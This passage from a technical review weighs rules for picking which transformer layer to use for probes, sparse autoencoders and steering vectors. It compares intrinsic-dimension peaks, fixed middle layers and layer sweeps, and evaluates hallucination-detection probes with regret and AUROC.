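A value near 0 means texts close together at layer A are also close together at layer B. A value near 1 means closeness at A gives no information about closeness at B, since a random text has an average rank of about $N/2$. Values up to 0.1 counted as low. With 10,000 texts, 0.1 corresponds to an average rank of 500, which is a fairly loose standard.

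The imbalance from each layer to the first layer was highest around the dimension peak. Texts that were neighbours at the peak had usually not been neighbours at the input, so the models were by then organising the texts by something other than their initial representation. Layers in the peak also predicted fewer of the layers after them than other layers did. But layers in the peaks of different models predicted each other well, which suggests that the models organised the texts in similar ways there. Some layers outside the peaks also showed this similarity, so it doesn't require a peak.

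To find out what kind of information was present, they trained probes at every layer. Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units, and they repeated the training with five random seeds. Two tasks tested surface information:

- Sentence Length: predict which of five length ranges a sentence falls into.
- Word Content: identify which of 1,000 given words appears in the sentence.

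Three more tasks tested grammar and meaning:

- Bigram Shift: detect whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words.
- Coordination Inversion: detect whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order.
- Odd Man Out: detect whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb.

Accuracy on Sentence Length began to fall sharply at the start of the peak or just before it. Accuracy on Word Content fell after the first few layers and tended to recover after the peak, perhaps because the model was preparing to output particular words. On the other three tasks, accuracy was generally at or near its highest within the peak. As a control, Cheng and colleagues trained the same probes on shuffled labels, and accuracy stayed at chance at every layer, so the real results don't come from probes powerful enough to memorise arbitrary labels.

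OPT provides the best evidence that these changes are tied to the peak rather than to a fixed fraction of a model's depth, though it is only one model. Its peak comes later than in the other models, and its probes for grammar and meaning also reached their highest accuracy later. Its accuracy on sentence length held fairly steady until the peak began.

The choice of tasks limits how far the result extends. All three tasks on grammar and meaning ask whether someone has altered a sentence, which is a narrow range of what a probe might look for. Cheng and colleagues also left out three tasks, on verb tense and on whether the subject and object are singular or plural, because accuracy was near its ceiling across the layers. They suspected that the models were exploiting accidental patterns in the data. Excluding these tasks makes sense in a study of abstraction, but the near-ceiling accuracy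 means that someone probing for one of these properties could have used a layer well before the peak.

Cheng and colleagues also tried two tasks closer to practical uses of probes. They trained linear classifiers to detect positive film reviews (25,000 reviews) and toxic comments (30,588 comments). In all five models, accuracy levelled off within the peak and stayed high afterwards. They had measured the profile on general text, so in these cases a profile from one kind of text was informative about a probe trained on another.

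They also compared the peak with each model's surprisal, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Models with an earlier peak tended to predict better (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01), as did models with a higher peak, though that tendency was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09). These figures treat each of the 15 combinations of model and text collection as a separate data point, but the three points from each model are not independent. With the five models as data points instead, only a perfect rank correlation would be significant at the 5% level, so these correlations are suggestive at best. They also compare different models, so they don't establish which layer is best within one model.

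### "Not before the peak" or "at the peak"

If accuracy levels off within the peak and stays about the same afterwards, a probe should go no earlier than the peak, but these results give little reason to put it there rather than ten layers later. In the invented profile, they would rule out layer 2 but would not help choose among layers 9, 12 and 15, which three of the rules pick.

They also give little reason to stop using the middle layer. In four of the five models, layer 16 of 32 was inside the peak. The exception is again OPT, where layer 16 comes just before the peak. A rule based on the first peak could be useful for models like OPT, so a test that includes only models with the usual profile can't show much about the rule's value.

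Wang, Cao and colleagues make the stronger claim that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, while the late peak comes from word-level information returning as the model prepares its output. The recovery on Word Content in the earlier experiments fits this explanation. But OLMo doesn't fit it well, because its late peak is as high as its first, and Cheng and colleagues found that some of its probes for grammar and meaning also peaked late in accuracy. So the layers at the late peak don't always contain only surface information.

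To support their explanation, Wang, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the first effective peak and at the three layers on either side. On Odd Man Out, the peak layer scored highest, at 0.825, but all seven layers scored at least 0.817. For sorting news articles into four topics, all seven layers scored between 0.983 and 0.984. For sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, such as artists and buildings, the layer just before the peak scored highest (0.840, against 0.839 at the peak), and the score fell to 0.775 three layers after the peak.

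They conclude that the peak is "not merely a coincidental choice". The first two tasks can't support this, because their curves are almost flat. The third suggests that some information becomes harder to read soon after the peak, which would be a reason to prefer the peak over later layers. However, this is one task on one model, and the score was slightly higher one layer before the peak.

### The argument for the valley

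Valeriani and colleagues (2023), whose earlier work Cheng and colleagues discuss, reached a different conclusion. They mainly studied transformers trained on protein sequences and images. In these, the dimension rose in the first layers, fell steeply in the middle, and then either stayed level or formed a second, shallow peak. Information about meaning, such as what an image shows, emerged at the end of the first peak, so they recommended taking representations for other tasks from the valley. Their evidence on language was a preliminary analysis of one model on one dataset.

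Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Valeriani and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens in a sequence, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token's activation. The two can behave quite differently because the last token's activation is also used to predict the next token.

The type of probe also differed. Valeriani and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which tests whether points with the same label are close together. This works poorly when activations also vary in many other ways. Suppose that one coordinate is +1 or −1 depending on the label, and that $m$ other coordinates vary independently with variance 1. A difference in label adds 4 to the squared distance between two points. The other coordinates add $2m$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8m}$, which is 8.9 for $m = 10$ and 12.6 for $m =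 20$. As $m$ grows, the label therefore has less influence on which points are neighbours. A linear classifier can ignore the other coordinates, however many there are.

A layer with high dimension could therefore be good for a trained probe but bad for a nearest-neighbour classifier, so both teams may be right about their own methods. The valley would then suit uses that depend on distances, such as clustering or searching for similar texts. A trained probe could work at the peak, and also in the valley because accuracy in the language models mostly stayed level after the peak.

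The training objective may matter too. A model that reconstructs images has to produce fine visual detail at its output, so its last layers may need little information about what the image shows. A language model needs the meaning of a text to predict the next word, which Cheng and colleagues give as a reason why abstract information persists through their models' later layers. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing objectives on the same kind of data.

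Theory doesn't settle the question either. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which high dimension helps a system learn new categories from a few examples, and other work, mostly on vision, in which low dimension makes representations more robust to noise and easier to separate linearly. A general appeal to "richer" or "simpler" representations could therefore justify choosing a layer at either the peak or the valley.

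### When the answer appears

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* instead links the peak to the point where a model settles on an answer. The researchers gave 28 models multiple-choice questions and applied each model's output step to the last token's activation at every layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. In most models, the dimension of the MLP outputs peaked at about the layer where these early answers became confident, or slightly before it. Larger models tended to reach the peak earlier.

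This claim differs from the one about abstract information, because a model could represent a question's meaning long before it selects an answer. The method also can't show which layer first contains the answer. The output step can only read information in the form that the last layer uses, and an earlier layer may contain the answer in another form that a trained probe could detect.

It is also unclear whether the residual stream has the relevant peak. The paper reports only gradual trends there in its main findings, but the caption of its first figure links the sudden improvement in answers to a sharp peak in the stream.

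If the first peak does mark the point where an answer forms, a probe that detects the model's answer would probably need a layer after that point. A steering vector meant to change the answer may need an earlier layer, so that later layers can still respond to the change. The paper suggests that its findings might guide future interventions, but it doesn't derive a rule for placing them.

### From the peak to the tool

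Cheng and colleagues suggest using intrinsic dimension to prune models (remove layers), choose which layers to fine-tune, stitch parts of different models together, and predict brain activity from a model's activations, but only as ideas for future work. They use probes to study the peak in intrinsic dimension, and don't propose it as a place for sparse autoencoders or steering vectors.

Hendel and colleagues (2023) found that models form "task vectors", activations that represent a task given through worked examples. Cheng and colleagues observe that the layers where this happens look "superficially consistent" with the peak in intrinsic dimension, and they call for more careful study of how the intrinsic-dimension profile relates to specific mechanisms.

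Getting from their results to a rule for placing tools takes several further steps. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Trained models have a first peak in intrinsic dimension when they process coherent text.
2. During this peak, activations first contain abstract information about the text.
3. The high dimension is a cause or a reliable sign of this, and the two don't merely happen to occur at similar depths.
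4. The property that someone wants to read or change is abstract in the same sense.
5. The tool can use this information better at the peak than at later layers.
6. What makes information easy for a classifier to read also makes a layer suitable for the tool.

The existence of the peak has the strongest support. The peak appeared in all five models and in three sizes of Pythia, and experiments with shuffled text and untrained models show that a prominent peak depends on both coherent input and training.

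The evidence that abstract information first appears at the peak is correlational. Probes show what a classifier can read at each layer, and in the models tested, abstract information becomes readable at about the same layer as the peak. The late peak in OPT strengthens this evidence, but the set of tasks is narrow. The claim is probably right for many ordinary properties of text, though properties such as verb tense may be readable much earlier.

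The link between high dimension and abstract information is also correlational, and less certain. Both change with depth, and a third factor could cause them. A direct test would keep the dimension low at some layers and check whether the model still extracts the same information. Cheng and colleagues propose such experiments, as well as removing layers inside and outside the peak, but did not run them.

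Fine-tuning gives a reason to doubt the rule of choosing layers with high intrinsic dimension. Fine-tuned models generally have activations of lower intrinsic dimension than models given worked examples in the prompt, yet they answer more accurately. Higher dimension therefore isn't a general sign of more useful activations, though this doesn't refute the rule, because the comparison is between ways of adapting a model rather than between layers within one model. Doimo and colleagues compared the same two methods in 2024, but according to *Geometry of Decision Making*, they focused on how activations cluster by meaning rather than on how dimension changes, so their work doesn't resolve the question.

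An image model provides weak evidence in the other direction. Wang, Cao and colleagues found that its intrinsic dimension rose through the layers to a peak at the second-last one, and that its probes were also most accurate at the end. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension would therefore have worked better than choosing a middle layer. But dimension and accuracy both rose with depth, so always using the last layer would have worked just as well.

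Measuring the profile can't show whether the target property is abstract in the right sense, which depends on the application. Sentence length is not, and in the experiments with it, the information disappears at the peak. A probe for the truth of an answer is more likely to meet the condition than a probe for formatting or particular words. For a property such as deception, it isn't obvious in advance how much the signal depends on meaning and how much on word choice.

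The weakest step in the argument for probes is the claim that the peak is better than later layers. Most of the accuracy curves level off and stay level, which is evidence against the claim. The encyclopedia task supports it, but the nearest-neighbour results favour the valley. Without this claim, the argument gives only a lower bound on depth, which could still be useful because a layer sweep could skip everything before the peak.

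The last step holds almost by definition for probes, but it is an additional assumption for sparse autoencoders and steering vectors. None of the experiments on the peak tested whether a sparse autoencoder learns more useful features there. Different models' peak layers are similar, which might be a reason to expect features that recur across models. However, the similarity is in which texts are neighbours, and two layers can agree on that while containing quite different features.

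For steering, some of the evidence even counts against choosing the peak. Layers in the peak predicted relatively few of the layers after them, so the model reorganises the information considerably after that point. A vector added at the peak might lose its intended meaning as a result, or it might have more influence because the model still has more processing to do. Information imbalance can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it measures how whole sets of texts are arranged, not what happens to a single added direction.

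## Middle layers, layer sweeps and how to score a choice

The alternatives to choosing a layer from a dimension profile are using a fixed middle layer, which takes no compute to select, and sweeping every layer, which should find the best one but takes the most compute.

### Why people take a middle layer

Much of the evidence for middle layers comes from Skean and colleagues, who used each layer's activations as embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) and scored them on 32 English tasks. Ten tasks involved classifying texts, nine comparing the meanings of two sentences, six clustering, and the rest matching pairs of texts or ranking candidates. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which fills in missing words; and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. On average, the best intermediate layer beat the final layer by 2 to 16 percentage points.

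This is good evidence against using the final layer by default, but weaker evidence for using the exact middle. It compares the final layer with the best of the others, which is often near the midpoint but can be several layers away. The pattern also seems to depend on how a model learns. Of the five image models that Skean and colleagues tested, four kept improving up to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, did best at intermediate layers, and it predicts the next image patch much as a language model predicts the next token.

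Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, suggest why the middle might suit probes. They deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers, without any retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 prediction accuracy. The damage was greatest at the first and last layers and small in the middle. From this and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages of inference:

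1. Detokenization: early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the next layers build features that capture meaning in context, with little progress towards the next token.
3. Prediction ensembling: from around the midpoint, the model turns these features into a prediction.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers suppress features that the prediction no longer needs.

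One of their probes tested whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. They also applied the model's output step at each layer. The resulting predictions stayed uncertain until about the middle, then became steadily more confident. Neurons that promote particular tokens appeared around the midpoint and were most common about 85% of the way through the model.

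If this account is right, a middle layer is a sensible place to read meaning, because the features are present and the model has not yet started to discard them. It also gives a reason to expect accuracy plateaus. If removing a middle layer leaves the model's predictions mostly unchanged, the layers on either side probably contain similar information.

However, the stages are a hypothesis, their boundaries are gradual, and they don't single out the layer at exactly half depth. Choosing that layer is a convention, and so is using it for sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, which neither study tested. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) found that useful information was spread unevenly over depth and that the best layers depended on the task, which is another reason to doubt any universal default.

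Some default layer choices are based on very little evidence. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. One well-known model, GR00T N1, reads from layer 12 of 24. Its developers reported that middle layers worked better than the final one but published no table of results. In the most complete earlier sweep, each layer had only one training run, and the best layer beat the runner-up by 1.4 percentage points, less than the typical variation between runs.

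### How to run a fair sweep

A fair sweep uses separate data for fitting the tool at each layer, for choosing the layer, and for reporting the result. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, did this for steering, with 300 examples for fitting, 50 for choosing and 50 for reporting. Cross-validation on the training data is an alternative when examples are scarce. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes using five-fold cross-validation on all 32 layers of a model and choosing the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. This choice doesn't use the evaluation sets, so it can't bias the results on them.

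Choosing the layer with the highest score and reporting that score from the same data tends to overstate the layer's accuracy. Suppose all 16 layers of a model have a true probe accuracy of 0.88, and a researcher tests each on 1,000 examples. The standard error of each score is about 0.010. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 16 scores would be about 0.018 too high on average. Testing every layer on the same examples makes the errors correlated, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.75, the highest score would still be about 0.009 too high on average.

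Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge a milder case. When they checked their choice of layer at ten relative depths, they used the same held-out data to pick the best direction at each layer and to report its AUROC. They argue that this favours every layer equally. That seems broadly right for comparing layers, but the individual scores are probably a little too high.

Several random seeds are also necessary when training is noisy. Liu and colleagues used three per layer because most layers gave quite different results between runs. Seeds matter less for a simple linear probe, where most of the variation comes from which examples are in the training set.

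Starting with a coarse grid of layers reduces the work. In a 16-layer model, a researcher could test layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 first, then the layers around the best of these. This works if performance changes smoothly with depth, but it could miss a narrow peak between grid points. Sadeghi and Becker tested ten depths, from 1/8 to 7/8 of the model, which was enough to show that probe performance varied little from 3/8 onwards.

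The researcher should also choose the metric in advance, because different metrics can favour different layers. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), steering at layer 48 changed the model's log-probabilities slightly more, but steering at layer 44 changed its choices more.

A "fixed layer" in a results table may have been chosen by a sweep. In *Where to Steer* (2026), the fixed-layer baseline is the layer with the best average result after testing every layer with steering vectors built from the correct responses to each input. This baseline is much harder to beat than a middle layer chosen in advance, so a comparison should make clear which of the two it uses.

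### Regret, Hit@3 and the share of the gap recovered

Regret is the performance of the oracle layer minus the performance of the chosen layer. Hit@3 is the proportion of test cases in which the chosen layer is among the three best. (People also use the name for the reverse, where a rule ranks the layers and scores a hit if the oracle layer is in its top three.) The share of the oracle gap recovered compares the improvement a rule achieves with the largest improvement available:

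$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{chosen} - \text{baseline}}{\text{oracle} - \text{baseline}}.$$

To see how these scores behave, suppose that the invented 16-layer model gives the following probe accuracies.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .55 | .58 | .62 | .68 | .75 | .81 | .85 | .87 | .88 | .88 | .88 | .87 | .87 | .86 | .85 | .82 |

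The best accuracy is 0.88, at layers 9 to 11, so these are also the three best layers.

| Choice | Layer | Accuracy | Regret | Among the best three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global maximum | 15 | 0.85 | 0.03 | No |
| First effective peak, $w$ from 2 to 5 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.03 | No |
| First effective peak, $w = 1$ or at least 6 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.30 | No |
| End of the first peak | 9 | 0.88 | 0 | Yes |
| Valley | 12 | 0.87 | 0.01 | No |
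| Depth plateau beside the first peak | 7 or 8 | 0.85 or 0.87 | 0.03 or 0.01 | No |
| Middle layer | 8 | 0.87 | 0.01 | No |
| Last layer | 16 | 0.82 | 0.06 | No |
| Random layer | Any | 0.79 on average | 0.09 on average | 19% of the time |

Almost every rule looks good here because the score changes little around the best layer. The global maximum and the first peak are eight layers apart, but each loses only 0.03. Picking at random from layers 7 to 15 would do better than either, losing 0.012 on average. Only the badly tuned window loses much more. No rule can beat the middle layer by more than the middle layer's regret, which is 0.01 here, so that regret is worth calculating before testing anything more elaborate.

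Hit@3 is a poor guide when the optimum is flat. It counts the middle layer and layer 2 as equal failures, even if the middle layer scores 0.01 below the best layer and layer 2 scores 0.30 below it. Regret is more informative because it measures this gap.

Scoring a choice by its distance from the best layer can mislead in the same way. In one of the robot-control settings that Liu and colleagues tested, the best layer was layer 31 of 36, but using layer 16 instead lowered the success rate by only 3.2 percentage points. In another, the best was layer 3 of 28, and using layer 16 lowered the success rate by 8.3 points.

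The share of the gap to the oracle that a layer recovers depends heavily on the baseline. In the invented example, the first peak recovers 92% of the gap when the baseline is guessing, but a random layer recovers 76% on average. The first peak recovers 50% when the baseline is the last layer, and −200% when it is the middle layer, which scores higher.

This instability also affects real results. Hundia and colleagues used the unsteered model as their baseline and ranked layers by how well the training examples separate along the steering direction. On multiple-choice questions, the top-ranked layer recovered a median of 83% of the best layer's gain across 15 combinations of model and behaviour. But when they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards sycophancy, accuracy was 0.86 without steering, 0.88 at the best layer and 0.82 at the top-ranked layer. The share recovered is again −200%, although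 the best layer's gain was only one question in 50. The mean of the 15 shares is 62%, below the median of 83%. Any summary of shares should therefore include the regret for each case.

The score also depends on how a study identifies the oracle layer. If the study uses the layer that scores best on the test data, regret can never be negative, and that layer's inflated score makes every rule look worse. Hundia and colleagues instead used the layer that scored best on validation data. When the validation set is small, that layer may not really be the best, which makes every rule look better. Using validation data is more realistic because a real sweep has the same limitation.

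*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026), which compares sets of layers for each input, points out that an exhaustive search can't do worse than a fixed set it includes. A significance test that finds a gap above zero therefore proves little, and the size of the gap matters. In that paper, a shortcut came within about 2.6 percentage points of the exhaustive search in every setting, because many sets of layers were nearly tied.

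### When the first peak contains the middle layer

Flat optima matter more because the first peak often overlaps the middle layer, as it did in four of the five models that Cheng and colleagues studied. A rule that picks the peak will therefore often choose a layer on the same accuracy plateau as the middle layer, and its success there would be equally good evidence for using a fixed depth.

OPT is the model that separates the peak from the middle layer, because its peak comes later. The centre of that peak is only four layers from the middle, so how much the choice matters depends on whether accuracy moves with the peak. Suppose a second invented model has the same dimension and accuracy curves, both shifted four layers deeper. The first peak, now at layer 11, still has a regret of 0.03, but the middle layer's regret rises from 0.01 to 0.20. If only the dimension curve shifts, the first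 peak has no regret and the middle layer's stays at 0.01. A large advantage for the peak would therefore be strong evidence that it carries information beyond depth, but such an advantage can only appear in models whose peak is well away from the middle.

One statistical control is the partial correlation between dimension and accuracy, holding depth constant:

$$r_{DA\cdot\ell} = \frac{r_{DA} - r_{D\ell}\,r_{A\ell}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{D\ell}^2)(1-r_{A\ell}^2)}}.$$

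In the first invented model, the ordinary correlation between dimension and accuracy is 0.717. Layer index has a correlation of 0.534 with dimension and 0.798 with accuracy. Controlling for layer index gives a partial correlation of 0.57 between dimension and accuracy. That is fairly high, but the middle layer is still a better choice than the layer where dimension first peaks or the layer where it is highest. The correlation comes largely from the earliest layers, which nobody would choose and where dimension and accuracy are both low.

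Controlling for layer index also removes only a straight-line trend, but both curves are humped. Adding the square of the index allows for a hump and gives a partial correlation of 0.67. But the index and its square already account for 98% of the variation in accuracy, so dimension explains part of the remaining 2%. Neighbouring layers aren't independent either, so 16 layers amount to far fewer than 16 independent data points. A partial correlation is a useful first check, but it can't replace a comparison of regrets.

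A better test is to compare the dimension rule with a relative depth chosen on other models. For each model, the researcher finds the relative depth with the lowest average regret across all the other models, applies it to the held-out model, and compares its regret there with that of the dimension rule.

Liu and colleagues ran a version of this that favours the fixed layer, because they chose layer 16 with hindsight from all six sweeps. Always using that layer gave an average regret of 3.28 percentage points over the six settings. Their own rule, which scores each layer by how well its activations can be matched to the right robot action, gave 3.71, and the last layer gave 17.89. A layer chosen without hindsight would probably do somewhat worse than layer 16. Even so, their rule's large advantage over the last layer is little evidence that it would beat a sensible fixed depth.

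They also tested whether the entropy of activations, which is closely related to effective rank, could identify the best layer. Across the six settings, the rank correlation between success and entropy measured over a whole dataset ranged from −0.83 to 0.77. Because the correlation changes sign between settings, entropy can't be used as a general rule for choosing a layer, even if the correlation is strong in a particular model.

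The third kind of test uses unusual profiles. More models like OPT would help, since a single exception is weak evidence. Training checkpoints of one model are another option, because the number of layers stays the same while the profile changes. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) compares dimension with how well each layer's activations predict recordings of brain activity. The correlation was 0.85, which could partly reflect depth. The dimension peak also moved during training and settled at layer 13, where the prediction of brain activity was also best. This would be convincing if the best layer had moved with the peak throughout training, but a fixed depth could also produce agreement at the end alone.

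Researchers could also choose each model's layers by applying the rule to another model's profile, matched by relative depth. If those layers work just as well, the model's own profile adds nothing to the choice.

### What a sweep costs for each tool

Measuring a dimension profile takes little compute once the activations are available. Finding neighbours requires the distance between every pair of points, so the compute per layer grows with $N^2 d$ for $N$ points of width $d$. *TopoSteer* (2026) proposes a different geometric rule for choosing steering layers, which needs the same order of computation and no steering runs. With 10,000 points, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the distances take about 3 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations. Running a model with eight billion parameters over 10,000 texts of 20 tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁵, roughly a hundred times as many.

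A sweep for a probe takes almost as little compute. One pass through the model stores the activations for every layer, and some probes can be fitted very quickly with an exact formula. Batra and colleagues use this to choose a combination of layers from a small labelled sample. The computation is done once, and it grows with the number of layers and the sample size but not with the length of later training. A dimension profile needs no labels, but anyone training a probe already has them.

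Choosing a layer for steering takes more compute because the best strength can differ between layers. Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths at 22 layers, or 110 runs for each behaviour and model. Testing only the top-ranked layer took five runs, and testing the top three took 15. On multiple-choice questions, each run needs only one answer token per question, which takes far less compute than generating and judging open-ended text.

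For sparse autoencoders, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, recommend choosing the layer with held-out data. They trained dictionaries at all eight layers of a small 25-million-parameter model. But for Llama 3.1 8B they used a ready-made dictionary with 65,536 features from layer 19 of 32, and noted that using middle-to-late layers is common practice. Training a dictionary of this size on 650 million tokens, the amount they used for the small model, would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training one at each of the 32 layers would take about 20,000 times as many operations as measuring a dimension profile, not counting the computation needed to produce the activations with the language model.

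A selection rule is therefore most useful for sparse autoencoders and least useful for probes, though its value also depends on how people use the tool. A team that will run one probe on millions of conversations should sweep the layers even to gain 0.01 in accuracy, while someone exploring hundreds of steering vectors might accept a larger loss in performance for each. For the steering vectors, a rule that reliably produced a shortlist of three layers would save most of the work, even if it didn't identify the single best one.

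Testing a rule for choosing layers requires the sweeps it is meant to replace. Researchers can check a rule for probes on many models and tasks in a day. A convincing test for sparse autoencoders would require training them at layers throughout several models, including at least one whose intrinsic dimension peaks late, as OPT's does. Small models make this practical, but a rule that works on a model with eight layers might not work on one with 32.

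## Choosing a layer for a probe

Wang, Cao and colleagues ran the most direct test of using the dimension profile to choose a probe's layer. They proposed the first effective peak, which is the first peak that remains after discarding small early bumps, and used it to choose the layer for a probe that detects hallucinations (here, false answers and inaccurate summaries).

### The hallucination experiment

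The five models tested were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the 3B and 1B versions of Llama-3.2. Each model answered questions from five datasets. Prompts for CoQA, SQuAD and PsiLoQA included a supporting passage, while prompts for HotpotQA and TriviaQA contained only the question. Answers were limited to 30 tokens. Answers that exactly matched the reference counted as correct, and a language model judged the rest.

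Each dataset provided 9,000 answers for training, 1,000 for validation and between 7,405 and 10,000 for testing. The probe was a small neural network that read one layer's activation at the last token of the answer. The dimension profile was estimated with TwoNN from the training and validation answers, without their labels.

Wang, Cao and colleagues compared the first effective peak with six other ways of choosing the layer:

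- the highest intrinsic dimension at any layer (the global maximum)
- the highest effective rank
- the lowest curvature, which is the average angle by which the activations turn from one token to the next
- the lowest validation loss, which requires training a probe at every layer and measuring its error on the validation answers
- two rules based on how strongly, and how consistently, the validation answers would change the probe's weights if training continued.

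The last two did poorly in most cases. The table gives the average AUROC over the five datasets for the other rules.

| Model | First effective peak | Global maximum | Validation loss | Curvature | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.7253 | 0.6843 | 0.7250 | 0.6970 | 0.6860 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.8531 | 0.8071 | 0.8457 | 0.8472 | 0.7394 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.7895 | 0.7373 | 0.7853 | 0.7695 | 0.7013 |
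| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7542 | 0.7238 | 0.7536 | 0.7204 | 0.6696 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.7061 | 0.6476 | 0.7105 | 0.7022 | 0.6102 |

Probes at the first peak scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher than probes at the global maximum in every model. Across the 25 combinations of model and dataset, the first peak scored higher 17 times and the same 8 times, presumably because both rules gave the same layer. The largest gap was on TriviaQA with the base model, where the first peak scored 0.814 and the global maximum 0.618. On several datasets, the highest dimension was often in a very late layer, where probes worked much less well. This is strong evidence for choosing the first peak over the highest one when using the profile for this task.

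The comparison with validation loss is much closer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two rules differ by 0.0003 in AUROC. The standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.005 for a test set of 8,000 answers, half of them false, and about 0.002 for an average over five such sets, so this difference is well within sampling error. Over all 25 combinations, the first peak scored higher 11 times, the same 7 times and lower 7 times, with an average advantage of 0.0016.

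The first peak did worst relative to validation loss on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scoring 0.752 against 0.786. On the one-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.018 lower on PsiLoQA and 0.015 lower on CoQA, which is why its average there is slightly lower. Curvature also scored higher than the first peak on CoQA with Mistral, but only by 0.003. Still, the first peak matched a method that trains a probe at every layer, without using labels to choose the layer.

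The rule looks better on summaries. The two instruction-tuned models summarised documents from HaluEval and CNN/Daily Mail, and a separate model labelled the summaries for factual consistency. Probes at the first peak had the highest AUROC in all four combinations of model and dataset. For Llama they averaged 0.608, compared with 0.600 at the global maximum and 0.591 at the layer chosen by validation loss. For Mistral the averages were 0.771, 0.734 and 0.712, respectively.

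### Weaknesses in the comparison

Choosing the layer with the lowest validation loss is the closest of these rules to a layer sweep, but a sweep for AUROC should keep the layer with the highest validation AUROC instead. The two rules can lead to different layers because loss penalises overconfidence, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

The results for summaries suggest that validation loss and validation AUROC would have selected different layers. On CNN/Daily Mail with Mistral, the layer with the lowest validation loss had a test AUROC nearly 0.07 below that of the layer at the first peak. With 1,000 validation examples, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.015 if the classes are balanced, so a sweep by validation AUROC would be very unlikely to pick a layer that was really 0.07 worse. The first-peak rule's clearest advantages over a supervised method may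 therefore come from comparing it with a weak version of the sweep.

A more serious problem is that none of the results tables includes a trained probe at a fixed middle layer. Wang, Cao and colleagues do have a chart in which the first peak does better than the last layer. They also include EigenScore, which reads middle layers, but it scores answers from the spread of their activations and trains no probe, so its results don't show how well a trained probe would work at the same layer.

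The missing middle-layer baseline matters because the main finding is that very late layers are bad for this task and choosing the first peak avoids them. Choosing a middle layer also avoids them and doesn't require a profile. If a middle layer scored as well as the first peak, the experiment would show only that the global maximum is a bad rule.

Other results suggest that the exact layer could matter. Wang, Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes at the first peak and the six layers around it to detect correct answers. Averaged over the five question datasets, AUROC was 0.838 at the peak and between 0.802 and 0.826 at the other six layers. The peak layer was the best of the seven on three datasets and within 0.003 of the best on the other two. On these figures, using a middle layer one to three layers away from the peak would lower AUROC by between 0.012 and 0.035.

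However, some of these curves are jagged. On PsiLoQA, AUROC was 0.885 at the peak, 0.792 one layer later, and then 0.856 and 0.873 at the next two. The test set has 8,103 answers, too many for sampling error to explain a drop of 0.09. Each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, and the next layer recovered most of the drop, so a badly fitted probe is a more likely explanation than a loss of information. If fitting can move a score that much, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is weak evidence that one layer is better than another unless it holds across repeated runs. The paper's tables give a single figure for each result, with no confidence intervals.

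Wang, Cao and colleagues also plot how far the chosen layer falls short of the oracle layer, and describe the gap as small for their method. But the plot compares their probe with two other hallucination detectors, each using its own layer, so it doesn't compare different layer rules for the same probe. They also plot the gap without giving numerical values, which makes it hard to compare with other studies.

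### Where in the answer the probe reads

For one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the choice of token mattered more than the choice of layer. The model often keeps writing after it has answered, repeating itself or changing the subject until it reaches the token limit. The activation at the last token then partly reflects this extra text. Wang, Cao and colleagues therefore tried using the activation at the last token of the first sentence, which they found with a simple rule for detecting full stops.

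This raised the model's average AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875, with the layer still chosen by the first peak. Switching from the global maximum to the first peak had added only 0.041. Mistral usually stops after one sentence, so it improved much less, from 0.853 to 0.869. The comparison between rules changed little. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first peak scored 0.8752, validation loss 0.8748 and the global maximum 0.8496.

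In the first-sentence results for TriviaQA, larger windows did visibly better, which is an exception to the claim that the look-ahead window hardly matters. Wang, Cao and colleagues don't explain how they chose the window for each model. If they chose it after seeing test results, the labels would have indirectly helped the rule somewhat. This is probably a minor concern, because their results were stable across windows on the other datasets.

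The profile is about 20 seconds faster than validation loss, but the difference matters little because both methods need 10,000 answers, which take far longer to generate and judge. Effective rank took about 27 seconds to compute and curvature about 45, both longer than the profile.

### The layer after the highest local dimension

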